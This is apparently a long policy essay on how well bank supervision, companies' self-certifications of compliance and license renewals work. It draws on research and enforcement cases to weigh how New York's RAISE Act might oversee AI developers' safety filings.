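At the start of 1986, the other districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Many thrifts got their first thorough examination in two or three years, and staff made more than 500 criminal referrals. Risky investments stopped growing when the outside examiners and supervisors arrived, even though they knew nothing about the local thrifts beforehand. By a rough calculation, the gap in supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4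 billion. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), has the same main findings.

This is probably the best evidence that supervision changes what firms do, but it comes from an extreme case. Congress had just allowed thrifts to make new kinds of loans, and depositors had little reason to care how risky those loans were because their deposits were federally insured. Cutting a working staff to two people also reveals little about the effect of a cut of, say, ten percent.

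Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, studied a milder change, an unexpected reduction in the Federal Reserve's off-site supervision of small banks. The banks' market value fell by 7 percent relative to the book value of their equity. Bisetti attributes the loss to higher spending on internal monitoring and to managers taking more for themselves, which suggests that supervisors had been doing some of the monitoring that shareholders would otherwise have had to pay for.

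### The same bank under two examiners

Two competent examiners looking at the same bank should give it about the same rating. American law makes it possible to test this. Since the mid-1990s, many state-chartered banks have alternated between federal and state examinations on a fixed schedule of 12 or 18 months. The bank can't choose which agency examines it, and neither agency can time its visits for when the bank looks weak.

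In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) followed these banks from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners 38 percent. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69 percent. State examiners made 55 percent of the upgrades. A bank's average rating therefore got worse when federal examiners came and better when state examiners did, although both applied the same rules.

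The two groups differed most in how they rated management, the part of the rating that depends most on judgment. The banks seem to have noticed the difference, since they reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal examiners, and some of their figures began to change before those examiners arrived.

Agarwal and colleagues found that state regulators were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when the regulators had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that state officials went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

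State officials objected, and their association, CSBS (2012), sent the economists formal comments on an early version of the paper. Two of the four economists worked at Federal Reserve banks, which are among the supervisors being compared, and critics on the states' side saw this as a source of bias. The concern is reasonable, but the rotation schedule makes it hard to attribute the pattern to bias.

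Harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but Agarwal and colleagues offer some evidence that federal examiners weren't simply too pessimistic, since states with more lenient regulators had higher rates of bank failure. Correia and colleagues compared banks that happened to get a stricter supervisor early in the 2008 crisis with similar banks that got a more lenient one. The banks under stricter supervision recognized more losses and paid out much less in dividends. They were also 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, when the average bank in the sample had only a 3.4 percent chance of failing.

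Supervisors usually decide when a bank closes, so this result is not as bad for strict supervision as it looks. Strict supervisors closed failing banks about a year sooner. When these banks failed, the loss to the insurance fund was lower by around 9 percent of the bank's assets, compared with an average loss of about 23 percent. But strictly supervised banks also cut back lending of every kind, including kinds with fewer defaults, which hurt borrowers. Agarwal and colleagues had found no such effect over their whole period, so strictness may reduce lending mainly in a crisis. Both studies are about smaller state-chartered banks and may not apply to the largest ones.

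Supervision can also be inconsistent because examiners skip parts of the job. In January 2023 the FDIC's inspector general published an audit of InTREx, the program FDIC examiners use to review banks' technology. The bank answers a questionnaire about its systems, and examiners then work through a set of procedures and assign ratings. The auditors found that examiners had not completed procedures needed to support their findings and ratings, and that the FDIC had no process for supervisors to review the working papers before an examination ended. Parts of the program also did not reflect current federal guidance.

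This audit is a reason for caution about the statistical studies, which mostly record that an examination took place and the resulting rating. A technology examination is also harder to check afterwards than a loan review. Borrowers eventually repay or default, which shows whether the bank set aside enough for losses. If an examiner wrongly accepts a bank's answer about its backups, it might take a cyberattack to reveal the mistake.

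### How long does a rating stay accurate?

An examiner's rating describes a bank at the time of the examination, but the bank reports new figures every quarter. At some point the old rating must become less useful than the new figures, even though the examiner saw confidential records and the bank produces the figures itself.

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, compared how well CAMEL ratings and a statistical model identified banks that later failed. The model used seven figures from the call reports, such as capital, overdue loans and income, and used past failures to estimate how much each one mattered. The comparison covered 9,880 banks with a rating on file at the end of 1987, of which 244 failed between April 1988 and March 1990.

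The ratings did better than the model only if they came from examinations no more than two quarters old. After that, the model usually did better. The law now allows some banks to go up to 18 months between examinations, so their ratings can be much older than two quarters.

Hirtle and Lopez estimated a much longer period in *Supervisory information and the frequency of bank examinations* (1999). By their estimate, examiners' findings stop giving a useful picture of a bank's condition after six to twelve quarters (one and a half to three years), and sooner in bad years for the industry and at troubled banks. For banks with low ratings, the San Francisco Fed's *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?* gives their estimate as three to six quarters.

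The two results are compatible because an old examination can be a worse guide than new figures and still add useful information. Cole and Gunther asked when new figures become a better guide than an old rating, while Hirtle and Lopez asked when the old examination stops being useful at all. Hirtle and Lopez concluded that yearly examinations were about right.

Supervisors who use the model still need on-site examinations, so the contest is not a reason to cut them to save money. As Cole and Gunther point out, the model depends on accurate call reports, and examinations help keep them accurate. The thrifts around Dallas show how misleading the reports can become when few people check them. The model also needs data on many past failures, and it may miss a new kind of problem that hasn't yet appeared in the accounts.

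More recent data confirm that ratings work best at short range. Correia and colleagues found that the ratings could identify about 75 percent of the banks that would fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of the others. That is impressive, although supervisors can predict closures more easily because they partly decide them. Over longer periods, simple financial measures predicted failure better than the ratings did. Within a year of failure, only 7 percent of failing banks' ratings were still a 1 or a 2, which means satisfactory condition, but 52 percent were a 1 or a 2 over the whole five years before failure.

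### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had an overall rating of 2 when it collapsed on March 10, 2023. Correia and colleagues stress that banks rated 1 or 2 almost never fail within three years. But this bank failure was among the largest in American history, and the Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published an unusually frank review of its own work that April. The review describes what supervisors knew and what they did about it, which the statistical studies mostly miss.

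Supervisors knew a good deal about the bank's problems. It had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, largely by taking deposits from technology companies, and most of those deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about how the bank managed liquidity, its ability to pay depositors who want their money back. In May 2022 they issued three more, on weak board oversight, poor risk management and an ineffective internal audit department. That summer they lowered the bank's management rating to 3 but left its overall rating at 2.

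The next step was a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank commits to fixing its problems. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing one and had not delivered it when the bank failed, sixteen months after the liquidity findings. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and were expected to ask for another $100 billion the next day.

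With liquidity and management, the problem was mostly that supervisors had plenty of evidence but were slow to use their discretion to act on it. This was less true of interest rate risk, which did the most direct damage. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value as rates rose. When its own model showed that it was over its limit for this risk, it changed the model's assumptions. Supervisors did not deliver a formal finding on the subject until November 2022, and the review concluded that they had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was.

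The review also offers an explanation for the delays. Staff told the reviewers that in the preceding years they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before drawing conclusions. If that is right, supervisors were, in part, gathering more evidence instead of making a decision. Supervisors have usually been more forceful with smaller banks. According to Correia and colleagues, more than 80 percent of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had already been under a public enforcement action by a federal agency.

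Some critics focus instead on secrecy. Because the findings and ratings were confidential, depositors and investors could not react to them, and outsiders could not ask why the supervisors were taking so long. *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) argues that more disclosure would give investors better information and show how competent the supervisors are. The second benefit seems real, since the public learned about the 31 findings only because the bank had failed. But publishing a bad rating could start the run that supervisors want to prevent. Releasing findings after a delay, or after the bank has fixed the problems, would avoid some of this danger while still letting outsiders judge the supervisors.

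### The changes of 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since changed course, though not in the direction the 2023 review suggested. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, argues that examiners spent too much time on process and paperwork and too little on the risks that cause banks to fail. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published new operating principles under which its supervisors are to give priority to material financial risks. The OCC and the FDIC relied on much the same reasoning in their 2026 rule limiting their formal findings.

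Supporters of the change can also cite Silicon Valley Bank as evidence that a long list of findings hides the two or three that matter. Supervisors had issued dozens of findings against the bank, but they kept its overall rating at satisfactory and issued a formal finding on interest rate risk only at the end.

Michael Barr, who preceded Bowman and led the 2023 review, disagrees. He has warned that examiners need to act on weak management and controls before losses arrive, because afterwards it may be too late. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors issued findings about the board and risk management ten months before the collapse. A rule that made such findings harder to issue would probably not have led them to act sooner.

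The research partly supports each side. Agarwal and colleagues found that examiners disagreed most about management, which supports the reformers' complaint that this part of the rating depends too much on who does the examination. The finding that simple financial measures beat ratings over longer periods also supports paying more attention to numbers. But banks report those numbers themselves, and Gunther and Moore found them too favorable even at banks with good ratings. The thrifts around Dallas reported better capital ratios while their real capital shrank. Supervisors who want to rely more on financial figures therefore have to do more to verify them.

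Other changes have reduced routine examination and reporting. In October 2025 the OCC, under Comptroller Jonathan Gould, announced that from January 2026 it would drop examination requirements for community banks that were set by its own policies rather than by law. Examiners would fit their work to each bank's size and risks. The law still requires an examination every 12 or 18 months. This seems fairly safe for healthy banks, since Hirtle and Lopez estimate that an examination remains useful for 18 months or more. The risk is that a bank whose condition is worsening unnoticed will keep the longer schedule and lighter procedures that go with a good rating.

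In November 2025 the OCC also stopped collecting yearly data from community banks for its Money Laundering Risk System. These banks had been reporting on their products, customers and locations so that the agency could judge where money laundering was most likely. The OCC stopped in order to reduce the burden on small banks. But a yearly form lets a supervisor notice that a small bank has suddenly started sending large sums abroad. Without it, examiners have to learn of such a change from another source or wait until their next visit.

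The Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, which the FFIEC council of banking regulators introduced in 2015, was closer to a pure self-assessment. Banks used it to rate their own risks and to mark which of several hundred statements about security practices were true of them. The council withdrew it on August 31, 2025, saying that newer frameworks from other government agencies had superseded it. Updating a list of security practices every few years makes sense, because attackers change their methods. But if banks move to different frameworks, their answers will be harder to compare across banks and over time.

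It will take years to find out whether the lighter approach works. Correia and colleagues found that a typical failing bank weakens gradually over about five years, so a low number of failures in 2027 would be weak evidence about the effects of the changes made in 2025 and 2026. Revisions to call reports could give an earlier sign. If banks make fewer downward corrections after examinations, and their loans later turn out worse than they reported, examiners are probably missing problems they used to find.

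## When are companies' own certifications of compliance true?

Bank examiners can inspect a bank's records and make it correct its figures. Most companies that certify their own compliance are never examined this way, so whoever receives the certification has to decide how far to believe it. How believable it is depends on what the company would gain by lying and whether the person who signs knows the truth.

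### When concealment pays

Suppose a company has a safety problem it is required to report. If it conceals the problem, it gains G, which might be the revenue from releasing a product on time. With probability p somebody finds out, and the company then loses F in fines and other costs. Its expected loss is p times F, so a company that cares only about money will conceal the problem whenever G is greater than p times F. If G is $2 million and F is $10 million, it expects to profit from concealment if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent.

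The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the RAISE Act's penalty clause, limits F to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an honest report would delay a new model by a week, and the model would have raised the developer's revenue by 5 percent, the delay would cost a developer with revenue of $60 billion a year, roughly the scale of the largest ones, about $58 million (G). Even if the attorney general were certain to discover the concealment (p = 100 percent), the expected loss would be only $1 million, so more inspections would not make concealment unprofitable. F would reach G only after twenty separate violations, each penalized at the maximum.

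These figures make lying look somewhat more attractive than it is, because they use revenue rather than profit and leave out the customers a developer would probably lose if caught lying about catastrophic risk. But section 1427 gives private parties no right to sue, so the Act itself imposes little beyond the fine.

Now suppose that a false statement could get the developer suspended for long enough to lose 10 percent of a year's revenue, or $6 billion. Concealing the $58 million problem then loses money on average once the chance of discovery exceeds about 1 percent. But the threat deters the company only if the company believes it. If the company sees only a one-in-ten chance that an authority would really suspend a service that millions of people use, the chance of discovery has to exceed about 10 percent.

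Threatening the license can also encourage concealment. If the authority would suspend the license for the problem itself, an honest report also costs the company $6 billion, so G rises along with F. The company then does better by hiding the problem whenever the chance of discovery is below 100 percent. For the threat to make companies honest, the authority has to reserve the heavy penalty for lying and leave a company that reports its own problem clearly better off than one that hides it.

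### Signers who do not know

All of this assumes that the company knows about its problem. An executive who certifies hundreds of controls relies on what subordinates report, and perhaps nobody has tested half of those controls. A bigger fine deters the executive from certifying falsely only if it makes him check before he signs.

The best evidence on how often such certifications are wrong comes from accounting. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires the managers of a public company to report every year on whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. An internal control might be a rule that the employee who approves a payment cannot also record it. An outside auditor must attest to the managers' assessment, but a 2010 law exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the audit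 requirement, according to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress.

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, tested these reports by examining companies that later corrected their published accounts and evidently had serious control weaknesses when they published the wrong figures. Only 32.4 percent had reported a weakness at the time, and that share fell over the years. The other companies and their auditors had declared the controls effective.

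Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money from investors, which suggests that some managers knew about weaknesses and kept quiet. They were more likely to report one if their auditor had put in more effort or if they had recently changed auditors or managers. Closer audits and new people can find problems that were missed before, so some companies probably failed to report weaknesses because they didn't know about them.

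Rice and Weber acknowledge that their sample is unusual. A company that disclosed a weakness and repaired it in time might never have had to correct its accounts, so it would not appear in the study. Companies may therefore report more than a third of all weaknesses.

*Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies* (Bedard and Graham, 2011) used audit firms' own records of weaknesses, including many that never became public, so it gives a closer view of what managers knew. Auditors had found about three quarters of the weaknesses that companies had not fixed by the end of the year, usually by testing the controls. This figure probably understates how much managers knew, because they had more time to fix the weaknesses they found themselves, and fixed weaknesses were not counted. But managers tended to rate weaknesses as less severe than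 the auditors did. Companies must disclose only the most serious kind, the "material weakness", so the same clean report could come from a manager who honestly thinks a problem is minor or from one who would like it to be.

Early figures in Accounting Today's *Internal control flaws getting out of control* are consistent with this. Among companies whose auditors qualified their opinion of internal controls in 2004 and early 2005, 94 percent had certified those controls as effective in their previous quarterly filing.

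Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, in *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, used confidential data from the board that inspects American auditors and found that auditors also often failed to detect the relevant controls in the first place. They attributed this partly to a lack of expertise and partly to incentives, which are a natural concern when the company under audit pays the auditor.

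A later study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined what happened to companies that had told the truth. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, it covered 659 companies that corrected their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had warned of weaknesses beforehand, and 314 admitted to them only when they made the correction. Companies that had warned beforehand were 5 to 10 percent more likely to face class-action lawsuits than those that had not, and about 6 percent more likely to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their top managers were 15 to 26 percent more likely to leave. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the error, and they also appeared among companies that seemed to have misstated their accounts on purpose.

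The researchers' explanation is that a manager who has disclosed a weakness can't later claim to have been unaware of it. If so, the law discourages the honesty it is meant to encourage, because in the formula above it makes honesty worse for the manager and leaves silence about as bad as before. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake if prosecutors build their cases mainly from what the more candid developers have filed.

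### MORSECORP's cybersecurity score

Defense contractors that handle sensitive data must follow a federal list of security controls and grade themselves on it. A perfect score is 110, and each missing control lowers it, to a minimum of -203. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was actually -142.

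In the settlement, MORSECORP admitted that lacking some of the controls could have led to significant exploitation of its network or the theft of defense information. It had also used an outside email host for more than four years without making sure the host met the government's security requirements. Until January 2021 it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, although its contracts required one.

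The first score could have come at least partly from ignorance, since a company without a proper plan of its systems is poorly placed to grade them. Ignorance could not explain the score after July 2022, yet MORSECORP left the 104 in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. A certification that was true, or at least honest, when signed can become false because nobody corrects it. In *For Better or Morse*, Byers, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe the case as the first settlement of its kind over a failure to update a self-assessed score after a worse result from a third party.

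The gap came to light through a lawsuit by MORSECORP's own head of security, not through the Pentagon's reading of the score. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement* recounts that the suit, filed in January 2023, alleged that senior executives had known of the failures and had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars through false statements. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and the head of security's share was $851,000.

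That reward raises p at almost no cost to the government, because employees know things that an inspector would take weeks to find. The Act also treats reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge, so an executive can't escape liability by avoiding the facts. Neither feature carries over easily to AI filings, because the False Claims Act protects public money and a developer that files a misleading safety summary with New York State isn't asking for payment.

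### Davis-Besse

In the most alarming case, the regulator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio asked good questions in writing and had the power to shut the plant down. The reactor had a steel lid about six inches thick, and nozzles for the control rods passed through it. At similar plants, such nozzles had begun to crack. The cooling water that leaks from a crack contains boric acid, which can corrode the steel.

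In an August 2001 bulletin, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked operators of this type of reactor what inspections they had done, what they had found, and whether anything had kept inspectors from seeing the bare metal. An operator that did not plan to inspect the lid by December 31 had to justify waiting. The inspection required a shutdown, and the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refueling stop planned for the end of March.

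FirstEnergy answered that its past inspections were adequate. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) later compared its answers with the plant's own files. The company mentioned no obstacles when asked about them, but a 1996 staff report had recorded that staff could inspect only 50 to 60 percent of the lid through the small access ports. The company had still not carried out a 1994 plan to improve the ports. It also wrote that the 1996 inspection had found no leakage and that staff had just confirmed this by rewatching the videotapes, but the 1996 report showed that the inspection had not covered every nozzle. A signed work order from April 2000 recorded that workers had cleaned the acid deposits off the lid "without deviation", when they had left some there.

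The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until February 16, 2002. In early March workers found a hole in the lid the size of a pineapple. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) reports that acid had eaten through the steel to a lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had started to bulge. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, its core would probably have melted. GAO called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

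FirstEnergy had a strong motive to conceal the leak at its Davis-Besse plant because the regulator was powerful. The NRC later wrote that it would have acted immediately to shut the plant if it had known about the leak, so a truthful answer would have cost the company weeks of revenue. The NRC could have sought a fine of about $75 million for operating with the leak but proposed $5 million, as part of a total of $5.45 million. In the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), an official explained that the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC. A penalty equal to the gain deters a lie only if discovery is certain. The deception left FirstEnergy worse off because Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years.

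Individuals were also punished, though not heavily. Juries convicted an engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, and a manager, David Geisen, of concealing information and making false statements. The Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) reports that Geisen received four months of home confinement and three years of probation.

The questions were specific, as a good questionnaire's should be. Investigators could prove the answers false line by line, and prosecutors could use them, but this happened after the hole had appeared. NRC inspectors stationed at the plant had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with them, but according to GAO they did not recognize what these meant or fully pass the information on. Because the agency regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.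 While it weighed the company's letters, it had inspectors at the plant, and the plant's files held records that contradicted the letters.

### New York's yearly certification

Since 2018, New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) has required the banks, insurers and other firms it regulates to certify every year that they comply with its cybersecurity rules. NYDFS will also receive the AI developers' filings. On the original form, the *Certification of Compliance*, the board or a senior officer certified compliance "to the best of" their knowledge, after reviewing whatever documents they thought necessary. In 2017 guidance, NYDFS told firms that they did not have to send any supporting documents.

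Some of the certificates were false. Residential Mortgage Services, a lender based in Maine, filed a false one for 2019 during an NYDFS examination, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow. An employee had fallen for a phishing email and approved a stranger's login to her account, knowing she wasn't logging in herself. The company blocked the intruder and then did nothing more, according to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*. It had not told NYDFS about the attack within the required 72 hours.

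Two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, certified full compliance without properly implementing multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The penalty was $1.8 million, according to Orrick's *NYDFS, insurance company reach $1.8 million cyber breach settlement* (2021). Linklaters' *NYDFS to Covered Entities* fairly notes that many large organizations would find some delay in installing such a control understandable, and that NYDFS objected above all to the false certificate.

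Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, certified its compliance every year from 2018 to 2021. Then an intruder got into a mailbox with more than 100,000 emails containing personal and health information. According to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*, the company had no policy for deleting such data and had failed to turn on multi-factor authentication after moving its email to a new system. It took more than four months to report the breach. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $2 million and, as the National Law Review reports, to hire an outside auditor. NYDFS also imposed $19 million in penalties on a group of auto insurers, in part for improper certificates, according to *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*.

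In the Healthplex and Residential Mortgage cases, a breach or an examination revealed that the companies' certificates were false. Nothing in the certificates themselves had indicated a problem, and the cases don't show how many other firms signed false certificates but were never hacked. The certificates did allow NYDFS to penalize the companies for certifying falsely as well as for failing to comply.

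The old form also encouraged false answers. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It* explains that a firm could not certify compliance if it had found any shortcoming during the year, however small or quickly fixed. Hardly any large company gets through a year without one, so a firm with a trivial gap had to either sign something untrue or withhold the certificate and look like an offender.

NYDFS changed this in its 2023 amendments. A firm now files either a certificate of "material" compliance or an acknowledgment of noncompliance. In the acknowledgment, it lists the sections it did not meet, describes how far it fell short, and either gives a timetable for fixing the problems or confirms that it has fixed them. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign. These changes address both causes of false statements, because a firm now has less to lose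 by filing honestly and one of the signers is the person most likely to know whether it complied.

It might still fail for the reason that Rice, Weber and Wu found. A firm that acknowledges a gap has given the regulator a list of things to investigate, and if the firm is later hacked, that list will be the first evidence used against it. Other firms will watch what happens to those that admit gaps. If very few file acknowledgments while examiners keep finding gaps, firms will have concluded that admitting them isn't worth it.

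The RAISE Act has no equivalent of the acknowledgment, though the new AI office could add one to its form. In *New York's RAISE Act*, Loring (2026) expected AI developers to face NYDFS examinations about as intense as those under the cybersecurity rules, with detailed document requests and consent orders. Loring wrote before the legislature settled the final text, and the office will need far more staff before it can examine developers that way.

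### Measuring boilerplate

A company that wants to avoid signing a false certificate can fill it with boilerplate. Researchers who study corporate reports have developed computational methods for detecting boilerplate, and a supervisor with many filings to review could use them.

One method is to look for wording that many companies share. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting*, broke annual reports into overlapping four-word phrases and identified those common across companies. A report's boilerplate score is the share of its words in sentences containing such a phrase. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, found that boilerplate in American annual reports increased between 1996 and 2013, while the typical report doubled in length to nearly 50,000 words. Three subjects accounted for almost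 all of the added length, and one was internal controls, which Sarbanes-Oxley had made companies write more about.

The other method compares a company's report with its own report from the year before. A simple measure of similarity divides the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Suppose a developer writes "We test all updates before release to customers" one year and "We test most updates before release to customers" the next. The sentences share seven of nine words, so they are 78 percent similar. The measure can help a supervisor find sentences to read, but a supervisor who looked only at the score would think that little had changed, when the company had just admitted to releasing untested updates.

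Investors apparently don't read these sentences either. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by the economists Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared each company's reports with its earlier ones from 1995 to 2014. Most companies repeated most of their text, and those that changed it usually had bad news. Their share prices barely moved when the reports came out, but fell over the following months. Buying shares in companies that kept their wording and betting against those that changed it would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than standard risk models predict.

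Lawyers leave copied text alone when nothing has happened, so a change in the wording suggests that something has. If a supervisor made companies rewrite their answers every year to prove that they were paying attention, those changes would be hard to tell apart from routine rewording. It would be better to let companies repeat what is still true and mark what is new.

Similar text is also weak evidence of a false statement. Two companies that use the same security product may truthfully describe it in the same words. And counting shared words works less well now that a language model can quickly rephrase a standard answer in many ways.

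A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to interpret copied text. Delve, a startup that sells compliance automation software, helped its customers obtain SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant gives an opinion on how a company protects data. In March an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver published an analysis of hundreds of leaked draft reports and alleged that they were nearly identical across customers. The writer also accused Delve of inventing evidence, such as records of board meetings that never happened, and of drafting conclusions that auditors merely signed. Delve denied the allegations, saying that it doesn't issue reports, that independent licensed auditors reach the final opinions, and that it gives customers templates to document their practices, as its competitors do.

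Templates could well explain identical descriptions of controls, but they could not explain test results written before the auditor had tested anything, which is the more serious charge. The text of the reports can't settle that charge, however similar the reports are. Somebody could settle it by asking the auditors for their working papers, including the samples they drew and when they drew them.

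### The federal software attestation

The US government tried relying on its software suppliers' own certifications without routinely checking them. In 2020, Russian hackers had gotten into several federal agencies by slipping malicious code into an update from the company SolarWinds. The Biden administration responded by requiring software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the form in March 2024. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed to confirm practices such as protecting the environments where the company builds software and checking its code for vulnerabilities. Suppliers did not have to attach evidence, although they could send an outside assessment in place of the signature.

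In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a change that would have required suppliers to submit supporting evidence and CISA to check a sample of the attestations. President Trump canceled that plan in June. On January 23, 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement in a memorandum titled *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. The office called the old policy "unproven and burdensome" and argued that the policy had put compliance ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from setting requirements suited to their needs, and neglected insecure hardware. Agencies may still ask for the form.

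"Unproven" was a reasonable description, because nobody had systematically compared what suppliers signed with what they did. Sampling the attestations was the obvious way to find out, but the government dropped the sampling before it dropped the form, so the national self-certification program ended without showing whether the attestations were true.

### When self-regulation leads to improvement

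The available evidence comes from air pollution regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for facilities that find, report and fix their own violations, and a facility that uses this policy in effect promises to police itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn which kept that promise.

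Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. This fits the simple formula, since surveillance raises p. Scrutiny of competitors may also matter because it gives a company that spends money on compliance less reason to fear that a rival will undercut it by cheating.

Short and Toffel also found that facilities followed through more often when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, which fits the formula less well. They think a threat crowds out a company's own motives for complying, but companies that volunteer without being threatened may have been more serious to begin with. Either way, a promise made under pressure during an enforcement action deserves less trust than the same promise made at another time.

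Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's good intentions where it has them, but cannot replace inspections and penalties and is a poor way to reform the worst offenders.

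## What does a renewal date add to a license?

Many license renewals are little more than another signed certification, with the same weaknesses as New York's yearly cybersecurity certificates. But a renewal also has a deadline, which could help in four ways. It forces the firm to bring its records up to date. It gives the authority an occasion to test the firm again. It makes the firm show that it still deserves the license, whereas an authority revoking a license early usually has to prove that something is wrong. And because the authority might refuse to renew, the firm has a reason to be careful between renewals.

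Researchers have studied some of these effects by comparing drivers, doctors and cars under different renewal rules. They found a clear benefit only for the oldest drivers, and it probably didn't come from the tests.

### Renewing a financial license

A company that arranges mortgages or transfers money usually needs a license from each American state where it does business. The states share an online system, the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), and most licenses come up for renewal each year between November 1 and December 31. In 2025, mortgage companies and individual loan originators had more than 850,000 state licenses to renew, according to CSBS's *State Supervisors Urge Licensees to Prepare Early for NMLS Annual Renewal*. Fees are modest, such as the $1,500 for a mortgage company and $400 for a money transmitter listed in the Mississippi Department of Banking and Consumer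 Finance's *2026 MS Renewal Industry Memo* (2025).

NMLS's *Renewals Handbook For Companies* (2021) describes the steps for renewing a license. The company checks its latest filings, corrects anything out of date, attests that its record is current, and pays. The state regulator then approves or rejects the request. If the company has not filed a required financial statement, the system blocks the request. This is probably the most useful part of the process, because it makes the company produce the statement without anyone having to ask for it.

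Some of these checks don't rely on what the applicant reports. A loan originator can't renew until a record of completed courses shows enough hours of training. In its *Fall 2024 Mortgage Industry Update* (2024), the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions also told loan originators to authorize a new credit report and criminal background check.

Boards that license nurses, doctors and other professionals often renew a license based on a signed statement about training, then ask a random sample of people for their course certificates. Suppose a board audits 1,000 of its 50,000 license holders and 80 can't produce the certificates. The board can then estimate that about 4,000 people signed a statement they can't support, which it couldn't learn from the forms alone. Even if everyone in the sample had certificates, the board would know only that they took their courses, not whether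 they do their jobs well.

The NMLS renewal is mainly a check of records. States separately examine how companies treat their customers. The handbook lists even suspended licenses as eligible for renewal. Regulators encourage license holders to apply by the end of November to avoid delays, according to National Mortgage Professional's *State Regulators Remind Licensees of Early Renewal* (2019). With hundreds of thousands of requests to process in about two months, regulators can't look closely at many of them.

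### Older drivers

American states have different rules for renewing a driver's license and often change them, so researchers can compare the parts of a renewal. Some states let people renew by mail or online. Others require an office visit, which may include an eye test or, in a few states, a road test.

*Elderly Licensure Laws and Motor Vehicle Fatalities* (Grabowski, Campbell and Morrisey, 2004) compared states between 1990 and 2000. Drivers aged 85 and over had a 17 percent lower death rate in states that required them to renew in person. Adding eye tests, road tests or more frequent renewals made no clear further difference.

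*Driver license renewal policies and fatal crash involvement rates of older drivers* (Tefft, 2014) reports similar results from 46 states between 1986 and 2011. Tefft measured how fatal crashes changed when a state changed its renewal rules, using drivers aged 40 to 54 to account for other influences on road safety. In-person renewal was associated with a 31 percent drop in the fatal crash involvement rate of drivers aged 85 and over. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of 3 to 52 percent, and Tefft found no significant effect in any younger group. The two studies also cover some of the same years and states, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

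Requiring an eye test was associated with a 36 percent drop among the oldest drivers where they could renew remotely, but added nothing where they already had to renew in person. In-person renewal and eye tests both made the driver meet someone, either a clerk at the license office or a health professional. Knowledge tests and shorter renewal periods had no significant effect. Neither did road tests, but only three states used them, too few to rule out a benefit.

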